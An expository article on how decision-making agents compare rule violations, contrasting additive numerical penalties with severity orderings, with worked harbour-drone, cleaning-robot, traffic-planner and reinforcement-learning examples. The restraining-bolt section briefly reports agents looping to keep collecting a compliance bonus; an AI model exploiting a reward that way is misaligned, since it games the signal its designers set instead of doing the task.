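# Severity Orderings and Numerical Penalties for Rule Violations in Decision-Making Agents

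## Norms, violations and the need to compare them

In the study of decision-making agents, a norm is a rule about what an agent ought or ought not to do that the agent is able to break. A "no entry" sign sets a norm because an agent can ignore it, unlike a locked door. The agents may be people, but the literature mostly concerns artificial agents such as drones, robots and programs that plan their own actions under rules somebody else has written. Such an agent will sometimes have to break a rule, so its designer needs a way to specify which of two violations is worse.

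There are two common ways to compare violations. One assigns each violation a scalar penalty and adds it to the agent's other gains and losses. The other uses no numbers. The designer states only which norms are worse to break than others (a severity order), and works out from those statements how combinations of violations compare. The two methods lead to the same choice in easy cases, but they tend to differ when the choice is between many small violations and one grave one, or when the grave violation is only possible.

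### Why an agent may be unable to obey every norm

The simplest reason to compare violations is that there may be too few agents to avoid them all. Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum (2017), in *Severity-sensitive norm-governed multi-agent planning*, simulated a drone and a helicopter guarding a harbour against three unauthorised boats. If all three boats are in the restricted area at once, the two aircraft cannot intercept them all. At best, one can intercept a boat while the other reports to headquarters.

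Violations can also happen by chance. In the same simulation, an agent notices a boat in its own area with probability 0.15, or 0.75 if it is actively monitoring. An attempt to intercept takes two time steps and succeeds with probability 0.8, so a team can do everything right and still let a boat through. Because the boats move by themselves, the harbour can also enter a state that breaks a norm while every agent is idle. Sometimes an agent has good reason to break a norm on purpose, because, as Gasparini and colleagues point out, a violation now may prevent a more serious one later.

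Norms can also conflict. Criado, Black and Luck, in *A Coherence Maximisation Process For Solving Normative Inconsistencies*, describe agents that play several roles at once and so can be both obliged to reach some state of affairs and prohibited from reaching it. Editing the rulebook might remove this kind of contradiction. Gasparini and colleagues assume a rulebook without such contradictions and study functional conflicts, in which the norms are consistent but the agents cannot satisfy them all in the circumstances that arise. Editing helps much less with these conflicts, unless the designer is willing to drop a rule that works well in other circumstances.

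Some planners reject every plan that breaks a constraint (Gasparini and colleagues cite one by Wu, Jennings and Chen). This works if at least one plan survives. When none does, the agent still has to act, and some of the rejected plans are much worse than others. An agent that can only distinguish obedience from disobedience can't tell which ones are worse.

### The fence around the holiday cottage

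Many norms apply only under a condition. A conditional obligation is usually written O(p | q), meaning that p ought to hold whenever q holds. A state of affairs complies with it if p is true or q is false, so the norm "if an unauthorised boat appears, someone must intercept it" is satisfied when no such boat appears. Prohibitions need no separate notation because forbidding p is the same as obliging not-p.

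A contrary-to-duty obligation is a norm that applies only once another norm has been broken, and sets out how to limit the damage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example "If you have hurt your friend, you should apologise to her." Its rationale for such norms is that most of us neglect our duties from time to time, and it still matters what we do next.

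The standard illustration is a set of regulations for holiday cottages, which Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, state roughly like this:

1. There must be no fence around the cottage.
2. If there is a fence, it must be white.
3. If the cottage is by the sea, a fence is allowed.

The owner of an inland cottage with no fence has broken no rules. An owner with a white fence has broken only rule 1, and an owner with a black fence has broken both rules 1 and 2. The violation set of a state of affairs is the set of norms broken in it, so the white fence has the violation set {1} and the black fence has {1, 2}. Where repeated breaches count, a list with repetitions replaces the set. Someone who owns two inland cottages, each with a white fence, has the list 1, 1.

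Rule 3 is an exception to rule 1, which does not apply by the sea. Rule 2 is not an exception. An inland fence is still illegal when it is painted white, and Prakken and Sergot insist that the owner still has to pay any fine for having it. They are arguing against logicians who treat rule 2 as if it cancelled rule 1. That treatment avoids a contradiction but loses the fact that the owner did something wrong.

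Rules about what to do after breaking another rule have given logicians trouble at least since Roderick Chisholm wrote about them in 1963. The encyclopedia's version concerns a promise to help a friend. You ought to keep the promise. It ought to be that if you keep it, you do not apologise. If you do not keep it, you ought to apologise. You do not keep it. These four sentences are easy to understand together. But when they are translated in the obvious way into standard deontic logic (the textbook logic of obligation), the first two imply a duty not to apologise and the last two imply a duty to apologise, and an axiom of the logic rules out having both duties.

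Prakken and Sergot attribute the failure to the lack of degrees of badness in standard deontic logic, where a state of affairs is either ideal or not. A rule such as "if you kill, kill gently" depends on those degrees, because states with a gentle killing fall less far short of the ideal than other states in which someone kills. Prakken and Sergot propose ordering states of affairs from better to worse and reading a contrary-to-duty rule as a statement about the best states that remain, given the violation.

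So the fence example already includes a narrow comparison of violations. Rule 2 ranks the white fence above the black fence, but it does not help an owner who has to choose between a black fence and a breach of the fire regulations.

### Orders, policies and expected values

A partial order can supply the missing comparison. It is a consistent ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. Consistent means that a ranking with arson worse than theft, and theft worse than littering, must also put arson above littering in severity, and that no chain of "worse than" leads back to its starting point. A cottage rulebook might rank breaches of the fire regulations as worse than both black fences and late-night noise, but leave open whether the fence or the noise is worse. The fence and the noise are then incomparable, which is different from being equally bad. If they were equally bad, a little extra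 noise would make the noise worse than the fence, but if they are incomparable, they may remain so even with the extra noise.

Lexicographic comparison applies the most important criterion first and uses the next one only to break a tie, as when a medal table ranks countries by gold medals, using silver only when the golds are level. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) applies this to rules by giving each one a weight and a priority. The agent trades off rules of equal priority by weight, but no amount of compliance with lower-priority rules can justify breaking a higher-priority one. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) instead puts the norms as a group ahead of everything else the agent wants. Its algorithm first restricts the agent's actions to limit the cost of violations, and the agent pursues goals or reward only after that.

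When outcomes are uncertain, an agent chooses a policy rather than an outcome. A policy is a plan that specifies what to do in every situation the agent may meet, such as "keep watching, and intercept only if a second boat appears". *Decision Theoretic Norm-Governed Planning* (Gasparini, Norman and colleagues, 2016) defines a team member's policy as a mapping from everything that member has done and observed so far to its next action. A team needs one policy for each member.

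The expected value of a policy is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. A policy with a one-in-ten chance of two violations, and otherwise none, has an expected value of 0.2 violations. Some agents learn such values by trial and error. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a design by Neufeld in which the agent keeps two estimates for every action in every situation, one of the reward it can expect and one of the violations it will commit. The second estimate is based on a count that treats all violations alike, and the harbour example shows why this is inadequate.

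### The harbour and its five norms

The dispute between penalties and severity orders goes back, in these terms, to *Severity-Sensitive Robustness Analysis in Normative Systems* (2015), by Luca Gasparini, Timothy Norman, Martin Kollingbaum and Liang Chen at the University of Aberdeen. They contributed the paper to the COIN workshop (on coordination, organisations, institutions and norms) in Paris in May 2014. They objected that adding up penalties allows many lesser offences to equal a grave one, and proposed a partial order over norms instead. The journal article by Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum, published online in 2017 and in print in 2018, extended the idea to teams that plan under uncertainty.

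Both papers use much the same example. A drone, a helicopter and a patrol boat guard a restricted area of sea, under five norms.

| Norm | Content | Kind | Severity of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | The drone must always monitor the restricted area. | primary | bottom |
| O2 | If the drone is not monitoring, the helicopter must monitor. | contrary-to-duty, after O1 | middle |
| O3 | If an unauthorised boat is detected, at least one agent must intercept it. | primary, conditional | top |
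| O4 | If no agent intercepts the boat, someone must report it to headquarters. | contrary-to-duty, after O3 | top |
| O5 | The drone must not reveal its location. | primary | bottom |

Physical facts limit what the team can do about these. Neither the drone nor the helicopter can monitor and intercept at the same time, and a drone that intercepts a boat gives away its position. The workshop version adds a few more restrictions, such as allowing at most one agent to intercept at a time. Gasparini and colleagues admit that these additions are really standard operating procedures and should also be norms, but they wrote them in as hard facts to keep the example small. A designer can easily make this choice without noticing, and it matters because an agent will never consider breaking a rule that is built into its model of the world as a physical fact.

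With a single intruder and all three agents free, full obedience is possible. The drone watches, and the patrol boat or the helicopter intercepts. Other arrangements break something:

- The drone intercepts and the helicopter takes over the watch. The violation set is {O1, O5}.
- The helicopter intercepts, but the drone is not watching and neither is anyone else. The violation set is {O1, O2}.
- The drone watches, nobody intercepts, and someone sends a report. The violation set is {O3}.

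Anyone who just counted broken norms would pick the last of the three, which is the only one that leaves an intruder loose in the restricted area.

The severity order corrects for this. O3 and O4 rank highest because the operation aims to have every unauthorised boat that enters at least reported, and preferably intercepted. O2 ranks below them but above O1 and O5, because having somebody watch matters more than having the drone do it or keeping the drone hidden. The order does not rank O3 against O4, or O1 against O5. Gasparini and colleagues chose a partial order rather than a complete ranking because some obligations may not be comparable in severity.

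### The drone's choice

Suppose the drone is on watch and detects a boat. There is no patrol boat this time, and the helicopter is low on fuel, so it may or may not give chase.

If the drone intercepts the boat, it reveals its location and leaves its post, which breaks O5 and O1, but the helicopter can take over the watch. If the drone keeps watching and the helicopter goes after the boat, nobody breaks a norm, which is the best result. If both keep watching, the boat may slip through without being intercepted or reported, which breaks O3 and O4. We call the overall probability of this last outcome r and assume for simplicity that the drone's own interception never fails and that its location is exposed only once.

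A designer using penalties would assign a penalty to each violation, multiply the penalty for breaking O3 and O4 by r, and send the drone out if the result is larger than the penalty for breaking O1 and O5. A designer using the severity order would, on the usual lexicographic reading, first compare how likely each option is to lead to a breach of O3 or O4, and would consider O1 and O5 only if the options were equally likely to do so.

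How much the two designers disagree depends on r. Suppose the penalties are an arbitrary 10 each for O3 and O4 and 1 each for O1 and O5. The designer using penalties then sends the drone out whenever r is above 0.1, and the designer using the severity order sends it out whenever r is above zero. If the helicopter has an even chance of letting the boat through, both want the drone to intercept. If the risk is one in a thousand, the designer using penalties leaves the drone on watch, while the designer using the severity order still gives up its hiding place.

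## Putting every violation on one numerical scale

A designer who leaves the drone on watch when the risk of losing the boat is one in a thousand has given that loss a finite weight. People who favour penalties would say that every designer does this, knowingly or not. Obeying a rule uses fuel and time, and sometimes means breaking another rule, so whoever writes the rules has to decide how much obedience is worth, and a scalar penalty makes that decision explicit.

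Let a history h be everything that happens in one run of a task. R(h) is the reward the agent earns for the task itself, nᵢ(h) is the number of times it breaks norm i, and wᵢ is the penalty for breaking that norm once. For an agent with k norms, the value of the history is

V(h) = R(h) − [w₁n₁(h) + w₂n₂(h) + … + wₖnₖ(h)]

and the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected V. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so a designer can score a policy from its expected reward and the expected number of breaches of each norm, and needs nothing else.

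Shams, De Vos and colleagues use nearly the same formula, without the probabilities, in *Implementation of Normative Practical Reasoning with Durative Actions*. Each goal in their planner has a value and each norm has a penalty, both positive whole numbers. A plan's utility is the total value of the goals it achieves minus the total penalty for the norms it breaks. A valid plan must achieve at least one goal, so the agent can't avoid violations by doing nothing. The planner sums penalties over the set of broken norms, so each norm counts only once per plan, whereas the formula above counts every repeated violation.

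### The price of a lost boat

In this version of the drone's choice, the penalties are still 10 for O3 (intercept the boat) and 1 each for O1 (the drone keeps watch) and O5 (the drone stays hidden), but an interception can now fail. There is time for only one attempt, which succeeds with probability 0.8 and burns fuel worth 1. Somebody can always report the boat, so O4 can always be met. If the drone stays on watch, the helicopter gives chase with probability 0.5.

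| Option | Expected breaches of O1 | Expected breaches of O5 | Expected breaches of O3 | Expected fuel cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone intercepts | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | −5 |
| Drone keeps watching | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −6.5 |

The drone should go. If the helicopter gives chase with probability q instead of 0.5, the value of staying on watch is −10 + 7q, which exceeds −5 when q is above 5/7, or about 0.71. A commander who would keep the drone on watch at q = 0.6 can see that she disagrees with the weights, and by how much. If the other numbers are right, she must think a breach of O3 deserves a penalty below 7.5.

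### Four axioms and a finite price

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) provides the theoretical support for this kind of calculation. They considered preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any list of outcomes with a probability for each. A policy is a lottery over histories. Their theorem, in the form that textbooks now use, is that if an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms, every outcome can be given a number so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number.

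The first axiom, completeness, requires that for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. This rules out incomparable violations. Transitivity requires that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The usual defence is that an agent with circular preferences would pay a little for each swap around the circle and end up with its original option and less money.

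Independence requires that adding the same risk to two options not change which one an agent prefers. If the drone would rather reveal its location than leave its post, that preference should hold when both options carry the same one-in-ten chance of engine failure. The engine failure is equally bad either way, so it gives the drone no reason to switch.

The last axiom, continuity or the Archimedean axiom, makes the penalty for every violation finite. If A is better than B and B is better than C, continuity requires some probability, strictly between 0 and 1, at which the agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble between A and C. Let A be full obedience, B exposing a drone and C failing to intercept a boat. If the agent is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 0.1 chance of C and a 0.9 chance of A, and we set the value of A at 0 and of B at −1, then −1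 = 0.1 × (value of C), so C is worth −10. If the agent is far more cautious and the probability of C is one in a million, C is worth −1,000,000, which is still finite. If the agent would expose the drone to avoid any chance of C, however small, no such probability exists, and no real number can represent how bad it considers C. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that if one drops continuity and keeps the other axioms, each outcome gets a list of numbers, which the agent compares lexicographically.

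The case for finite penalties depends heavily on whether continuity is reasonable. Defenders of continuity can point out that anyone who drives to a shop for milk accepts a tiny risk of killing somebody. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler make a similar point about self-driving cars in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*. If avoiding collisions takes strict priority and there is some chance of a collision whenever the car leaves the garage, the car stays in the garage. This shows that a strict priority for avoiding collisions leads to absurd behaviour, but it doesn't show that every norm should have a finite penalty. Someone could accept the point about cars and still make an exception for, say, deliberate killing.

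The theorem gives each history a number, but it doesn't guarantee that this number is a sum of penalties, as the formula assumes. For that, the agent must also be indifferent between two coin flips. In the first, it breaks either both O1 and O5 or neither, and in the second, it breaks either O1 alone or O5 alone. The expected number of breaches of each norm is the same in both, so the formula scores them equally. A commander might reasonably prefer the second, because a drone that is both visible and off its post may be in much more trouble than the two separate penalties reflect. The designer can add a penalty for the combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of norms.

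### Fines and prison days

Economists know the idea that a penalty is a price from Gary Becker's article *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker assumed that people commit an offence when its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using their time and resources elsewhere. Punishment is then the price of an offence, measured in money for a fine and in time for a prison sentence. On this view, the best amount of crime is usually above zero. If catching offenders cost nothing and every offender paid a fine equal to the harm, people would offend only when they gained more than others lost.

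Police miss some offenders, which lowers the expected fine, so the fine has to be higher to have the same effect. If a program detects every violation by an artificial agent, the agent always receives the penalty, and the designer doesn't need to raise it to make up for missed violations.

The Cambridge Crime Harm Index applies the same kind of addition to a whole country or city. Lawrence Sherman, Peter Neyroud and Eleanor Neyroud presented it in 2016 as an alternative to crime totals that count a shoplifting and a murder as one crime each. The index multiplies the number of offences of each type by the starting-point sentence for a first offender in English sentencing guidelines, measured in days of prison, and adds the results. The starting point for murder is 15 years, or 5,475 days. Suppose a city has ten fewer murders than last year and 1,000 more offences with a starting point of ten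 days each. The crime total rises by 990, while the index falls by 44,750 days. A count of an agent's violations would mislead its designer in the same way, and the remedy is to weight each violation by its severity before adding.

The index measures harm after the event and isn't a guide to action, so it is weaker evidence about how an agent should choose. But it shows that a public body can derive usable weights from decisions courts and legislators have already made.

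### A robot that pays to suspend a norm

An agent has to detect violations before it can penalize them. Neufeld (2024), *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, separates the question of which actions deserve a punishment from the question of how large it should be. The first question can be harder than it looks. A hospital robot may obey "do not violate patient privacy" as written and still open a certain file, unless it also has a rule that opening this file counts as violating privacy.

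In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz detect violations with linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A norm is a pair made up of a weight and a formula. Their simulated vacuum-cleaning robot has four:

- Keep all the rooms clean (weight 1).
- Do not get damaged (weight 200).
- Do not injure humans or allow them to come to harm (weight 40,000).
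- Do not talk to people while they are speaking (weight 5).

An earlier method searched for the policy with the highest probability of satisfying all the formulas together. This fails when the formulas can't all be satisfied. The human in the simulation keeps making messes, so the probability of permanently clean rooms is zero under every policy, and the method gives good and bad policies the same score.

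Kasenberg and Scheutz get around this by letting the robot suspend norms at a penalty. A standard procedure turns each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks the norm by changing state according to what is true at each time step. At every step the robot chooses an ordinary action and, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays in its current state, as if the step had not happened, and the robot incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight. A penalty incurred t steps from now is multiplied by 0.99ᵗ. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty. As events unfold, the robot also recomputes which norms to treat as suspended at earlier steps.

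In one scenario, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will evaporate in three steps. Waiting means suspending the cleaning norm three times, for a total penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701. Vacuuming the puddle carries a penalty of 200, so the robot waits. In another scenario, broken glass is on the floor, and the human walks into the room with probability 0.125 at each step. Ignoring the glass for a single step carries an expected penalty of at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001, so the robot accepts the damage and vacuums up the glass.

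In the third case, the robot can warn the human about the glass, though this may interrupt a phone call. The interruption has an expected cost of 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. After the warning, the robot leaves the glass on the floor forever, which costs 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than the cost of vacuuming up the glass, which is 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans the room. But the 100 comes entirely from the discount factor. If the factor were 0.995, leaving the glass would cost 200, the total would be about 204, and the robot would vacuum up the glass, even though nobody had changed their mind about any of the norms. Kasenberg and Scheutz themselves call the discounting of future wrongs debatable.

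Since the norms come before any other reward in this method, cleaning competes with safety only because it is a norm too.

### Restraining bolts

In 2019, De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the restraining bolt, a way to control reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. They named it after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. The original bolt gives the agent extra reward when its behaviour satisfies a temporal-logic formula. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found that this extra reward causes problems with conditional norms and replaced it with a penalty for violations.

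An agent complies with "if you are at a tree, do not cut wood" whenever it is not at a tree, so it earns the compliance bonus at each of those steps just for staying in the game. In experiments, Neufeld and colleagues saw agents get stuck in cycles to keep collecting the bonus.

In a small worked example, a merchant earns 50 points for collecting a resource and 100 for each one it unloads at the market, and a norm forbids it to take wood. It can obey and deliver only ore, or break the norm and deliver both ore and wood. It can also stay in a dangerous area, making hopeless escape attempts until it reaches maximum damage after the 15th and loses 50 points. With a discount factor of 0.9, delivering only ore beats taking the wood only if the bonus per step for obeying the norm is above 103.1, and it beats stalling only if the bonus is below 60.0, so no bonus makes delivering only ore the best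 choice.

If the merchant instead receives a penalty for taking the wood, the penalty must still exceed 103.1 to deter this, but it no longer has an upper limit because the merchant earns nothing for stalling.

The revised mechanism works as follows:

1. The designer writes down the condition for a violation. For "if q, then p ought to hold", this is "at some point q is true and p is false".
2. A program turns the condition into an automaton, whose state becomes part of what the agent observes.
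3. When the automaton reaches a final state, the agent has broken the norm, and the program subtracts the penalty from its reward for that step.
4. The automaton resets, so that it can detect the next violation.

Without the reset, the agent would have no reason to behave after its first offence. Neufeld and colleagues illustrate this with a merchant that receives a penalty of 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over its goods when attacked there. The second norm is a contrary-to-duty obligation. When the map forces the merchant through one dangerous area, it hands over its goods and then avoids a second dangerous area, even though the route through that area has more resources. The two penalties are separate, as they are for the inland fence and its colour. If taking wood is banned but permitted in some circumstances, the permission adds back exactly what the ban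 subtracts.

In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan later proved that if one policy is the best available for every norm at once, it minimises the discounted number of violations of each norm. No such policy exists when norms conflict, and in that case they derive penalties from a priority order.

### Penalty points in traffic

Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, apply penalties to an agent that plans its route before it sets out. The designer writes traffic rules in a policy language and gives each prohibition or obligation a penalty of 1 to 3 points. A single rule can have several penalties. For instance, on roads with limits under 55 mph, the agent gets 1 point for exceeding the limit by more than 5 but less than 10 mph, 2 points for 10 to 19 mph and 3 points for 20 mph or more.

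A translator turns the rules into a logic program. At each time step, the program determines which rules apply after exceptions and records the points for every rule that the planned action breaks, then adds up the points over the whole plan. An earlier system by Harders and Inclezan had a "risky" mode that ignored the rules and chose the plan with the fewest steps, so it treated a plan to drive through a crossing full of pedestrians as no worse than a plan to break the speed limit.

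On one journey, the agent can take a route with a "Do not enter" sign or a route with a stopped school bus. In emergency mode, it drives past the sign and speeds on all four stretches of road. These five violations carry 3 points each, for a total of 15, and the trip takes 30 time units. In non-emergency mode, it takes the other route, stops for the bus, and arrives after 67 time units with no points.

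Tummala and Inclezan rank time and points by priority rather than putting them on a single scale. In emergency mode the agent minimises time first and uses points only to break ties, and in the other mode it does the reverse. With a single scale, the choice between these two plans would depend on whether 37 time units are worth more than 15 points, and a mildly urgent errand might justify a plan in between.

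The scale also penalises the most serious violations too lightly. Driving on while pedestrians cross adds 3 points, the same as speeding by 20 mph. Tummala and Inclezan respond by giving the rules about pedestrians and school buses a much higher penalty, such as 50, and discarding every plan that incurs it. The 50 only marks which plans to discard, however much time they would save. In one test the emergency agent drives at 85 mph on a road with a 25 mph limit, stops for pedestrians, and speeds off again. It stops because of the hard constraint, so stopping here is not evidence for adding up points. For cases where some harm is unavoidable, Tummala and Inclezan suggest minimising it before anything else, which is a priority rule.

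### What a single number makes easier

The strongest practical argument for penalties is that they turn a problem about norms into one that existing software can solve. An agent with a restraining bolt still maximises one reward, so ordinary learning algorithms apply. Neufeld and colleagues used a standard deep-learning library to train agents on the game Pac-Man, where eating a ghost earns 200 points, and penalised them for eating ghosts. The penalty reduced the number of ghosts eaten per game from about 3.7 to fewer than 0.01. Under one of the two learning algorithms, the penalised agents also won 93% of their games, up from 84%, though their average score fell from about 1,490 to 869 because they gave up the points for ghosts.

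Giving each plan a single number also lets the agent rank every pair of plans, including pairs that nobody thought of when writing the rules. An agent that meets an unforeseen choice at sea can't wait for its designer to decide whether two violations are comparable. And when the agent chooses badly, the separate terms show how much each violation added to the total. The traffic planner lists each penalty with its rule and time step. This partly answers Neufeld's worry that when an agent learns a single "ethical" utility function from human behaviour, it may be impossible to find out what went wrong.

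Handling norms can take a lot of computation even when each violation has a numerical penalty. The agent must track an automaton for each norm along with the state of the world, and the number of combined states can grow exponentially with the number of norms. Kasenberg and Scheutz report that their method quickly becomes intractable even for moderately sized sets of norms.

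## Ordering violations by severity

The Cambridge Crime Harm Index compares one year with another by adding up prison sentences. In their workshop paper, Gasparini and colleagues use prison sentences to argue that agents shouldn't choose between violations by comparing such totals. Suppose a robbery typically gets six months and a murder 25 years, or 300 months. Fifty robberies then have the same total as one murder. An agent that minimised the total would be indifferent between the two, and would commit a murder to avoid 51 robberies.

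The journal article by Gasparini and colleagues adds some evidence about how people already classify wrongdoing. It quotes a textbook by Andrew Ashworth on fair labelling, the criminal law principle that the names of offences should "represent fairly the nature and magnitude of the law-breaking". American law, for instance, separates felonies from misdemeanours. Such labels show that people sort offences into kinds, but they are weak evidence against adding violations together, because a legal system can give theft and murder different names and still impose a very long sentence for a very long series of thefts.

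Security classifications fit the argument more closely. According to Gasparini and colleagues, revealing one document at a higher classification is always worse than revealing any amount of information at a lower one. Actual practice is less strict, since quantity sometimes matters here too. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allowed officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they revealed something that none of them revealed alone.

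Their last point is that authorities set a penalty after the event, when they know the circumstances, and may excuse a violation if the alternative was worse. The workshop paper mentions an undercover policeman who must choose between joining robberies and committing a murder to gain trust. He can't look up his sentence in advance, but he knows which crime is worse. Gasparini and colleagues conclude that an agent has only an order of severity to guide its decision. That seems too strong, because someone who doesn't know a penalty can still estimate it, as lawyers regularly do for their clients.

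### Three separate complaints

The robbery example combines three complaints about penalties, which are easier to assess one at a time.

The mildest objection to adding up penalties is that the numbers may show which violations are worse without showing by how much. If courts punish murder more heavily than robbery, we can infer that murder is worse, but not that it is 50 times worse, just as a runner who finishes tenth hasn't necessarily taken ten times as long as the winner. English courts don't simply add sentences either. Under the totality principle, the sentence for several offences has to be proportionate to the offending as a whole, which often makes it shorter than the sum. A supporter of penalties can accept all this and look for better numbers, for example by asking people to choose between gambles.

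Adjusting the penalties doesn't answer the complaint that lesser offences should never add up to a grave one. If the sentence for murder rises from 25 years to 1,000, it takes 2,000 robberies to match it, but enough robberies will match a sentence of any length. Gasparini and colleagues call this kind of sum an additive fallacy and cite a 1988 article by the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Kagan, however, was criticising the assumption that each feature of an act makes a separate, fixed contribution to how right or wrong it is. Moral philosophers disagree about whether it is reasonable to refuse to add offences together.

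The last complaint is that a single scale ranks all violations against each other. The penalties for exposing the drone and for leaving its post are either equal or different, so the designer cannot leave the two violations incomparable.

Someone can accept one of these complaints without the others. For example, they can believe without contradiction that some number of robberies is as bad as a murder and that nobody knows what that number is.

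### From single norms to violation sets

A severity order ranks single norms, but an agent usually has to choose between combinations of them. Gasparini and colleagues derive the ranking of combinations by building on prohairetic deontic logic, which Leendert van der Torre and Yao-Hua Tan developed in the 1990s. This logic treats an obligation as a claim about which states are preferable. According to *Prohairetic Deontic Logic and Qualitative Decision Theory*, the obligation to do α if β is done holds when no state with β but without α is preferred to a state with both, and all the preferred states among those with β have α.

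Logics of this kind have to deal with what van der Torre and Tan call the strong preference problem. Suppose the drone ought to watch the area and ought to intercept a boat, but can't do both. The first obligation makes the state where it watches better than the state where it intercepts, and the second reverses that order. If both preferences hold, each state is better than the other, which is absurd.

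Without information about severity, Gasparini and colleagues avoid this by leaving the two states incomparable. One state is then better than another only if its violations are a proper subset of the other's. This is safe but doesn't help the drone choose. If the designer specifies that failing to intercept is worse than failing to watch, the preference for intercepting overrides the preference for watching, and the second state is better.

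For any two violation sets A and B, the general rule is that A is better than B when both of these conditions hold:

1. B contains at least one violation that A lacks.
2. Every violation found only in A is less severe than some violation found only in B.

Violations that A and B share drop out of the comparison. The first condition stops a set from being better than itself.

In the harbour, O3 (intercept the boat) and O4 (report it if nobody intercepts) rank above O2 (the helicopter watches if the drone doesn't), which ranks above O1 (the drone watches) and O5 (the drone stays hidden). Applied to some of the results the team might get, the rule works as follows:

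- {O1, O5} is better than {O1, O2}. They share O1, so the comparison is between O5 and O2, and O2 is more severe.
- {O1, O2} is better than {O3}. They share nothing, and O3 is more severe than both O1 and O2.
- {O3} is better than {O3, O5}. Nothing is found only in {O3}, so the second condition holds automatically, and O5 satisfies the first.

So the order from best to worst is {O1, O5}, {O1, O2}, {O3}, {O3, O5}. If the drone has to choose between exposing itself while the helicopter watches and letting a boat through with only a report, it should expose itself. The order doesn't compare {O1} with {O5}, because neither norm is more severe than the other.

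A program can check whether A is better than B without comparing every pair of norms:

1. Remove the violations that A and B share.
2. If nothing is left in B, stop, because A is not better.
3. Starting from the remaining violations in B, follow the severity order downwards and mark every less severe norm.
4. A is better if all its remaining violations are marked.

The program processes each norm and each severity statement at most once, so the time this takes grows only in proportion to their number.

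The rule compares complete states, which helps with cases like a puzzle from Hansen (2007). Your mother tells you not to drive if you drink anything. Your best friend tells you to do the driving if you go to a party, and an acquaintance tells you to have a drink with him if you go. Your mother's wishes matter most and the acquaintance's least. You go to the party. Hansen thinks it is quite clear that you should drive and refuse the drink, but less clear what formal algorithm would explain why.

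Suppose your mother tells you not to drive if you drink, your friend tells you to drive, and an acquaintance tells you to drink, in decreasing order of importance. The violation-set order ranks driving sober first because it breaks only the acquaintance's instruction. Drinking and leaving the car breaks your friend's, drinking and driving breaks your mother's, and doing neither breaks both your friend's and the acquaintance's. An algorithm that repeatedly obeys the most important instruction that currently applies misses the best option. Your mother's instruction doesn't apply until you drink, so you agree to drive and then accept the drink. Her instruction now applies, but you can't follow it without breaking your agreement to drive.

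### What a severity statement commits the designer to

Under this rule, {O1, O2, O5} is better than {O3}, even though it contains three violations instead of one. Adding any number of norms ranked below O3 to the first set does not change the result, so lesser violations never add up to a graver one.

But this may go beyond what the designer knew. Someone who ranks O3 above O5 may only have meant to compare one breach with one breach. The rule turns that comparison into the claim that letting one boat through is worse than any number of exposures. Gasparini and colleagues complained that penalties add quantities to knowledge that is only ordinal, but it seems fair to reply that their rule also adds information the ranking doesn't contain. A court's sentences show that one murder is worse than one robbery, but not whether 50 robberies, or any number of them, would be as bad as a murder.

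A richer notation would let the designer rank sets of norms directly. The designer could then state that breaking O3 is worse than breaking O1 or O5 alone, but not as bad as breaking both. A commander who thinks an exposed drone that is also off its post is in serious trouble would need such a statement. The workshop paper also calls for this notation because several moderate violations may have much graver consequences in combination. Both papers leave the notation to future work, and the journal article points out that this would first require a way to derive an order without cycles from such statements.

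### Chains of comparisons and a repaired formula

In the violation-set order, as in any partial order, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Gasparini and colleagues prove this by going through the possible cases.

For any violation x that A has and C lacks, we need to find a graver one that C has and A lacks. If B lacks x, then B has a graver violation that A lacks, because A is better than B. If B has x, then C has a graver violation that B lacks, because B is better than C. If this graver violation is one that C has and A lacks, we are done. Otherwise, the same reasoning gives a still graver violation. Because the severity order has no loops and there are finitely many norms, this process must end, and it can only end with the violation we need. A similar argument shows that C always has at least one violation that A lacks.

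It follows that "better than" has no cycles. A chain leading from A back to A would make A better than itself, which is impossible because A can't contain a violation that it lacks.

The formula printed in the 2015 workshop paper doesn't have this property. It requires a single violation found only in B that is more severe than every violation found only in A. A hospital robot with four norms shows the difference:

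- p: do not open a patient's file without need.
- k: do not send a patient's file outside the hospital.
- q: do not leave a trolley in the corridor.
- m: do not block a fire exit.

Suppose leaking a file (k) is worse than opening it (p), and blocking an exit (m) is worse than leaving a trolley in the corridor (q), but the hospital hasn't ranked privacy against fire safety. Under the printed formula, {p, q} is better than {k, q} because they share q and k is worse than p. Similarly, {k, q} is better than {k, m} because they share k and m is worse than q. But the formula does not rank a robot that opens the file and leaves the trolley, {p, q}, as better than one that leaks the file and blocks the exit, {k, m}, because k does not outrank q and m does not outrank p.

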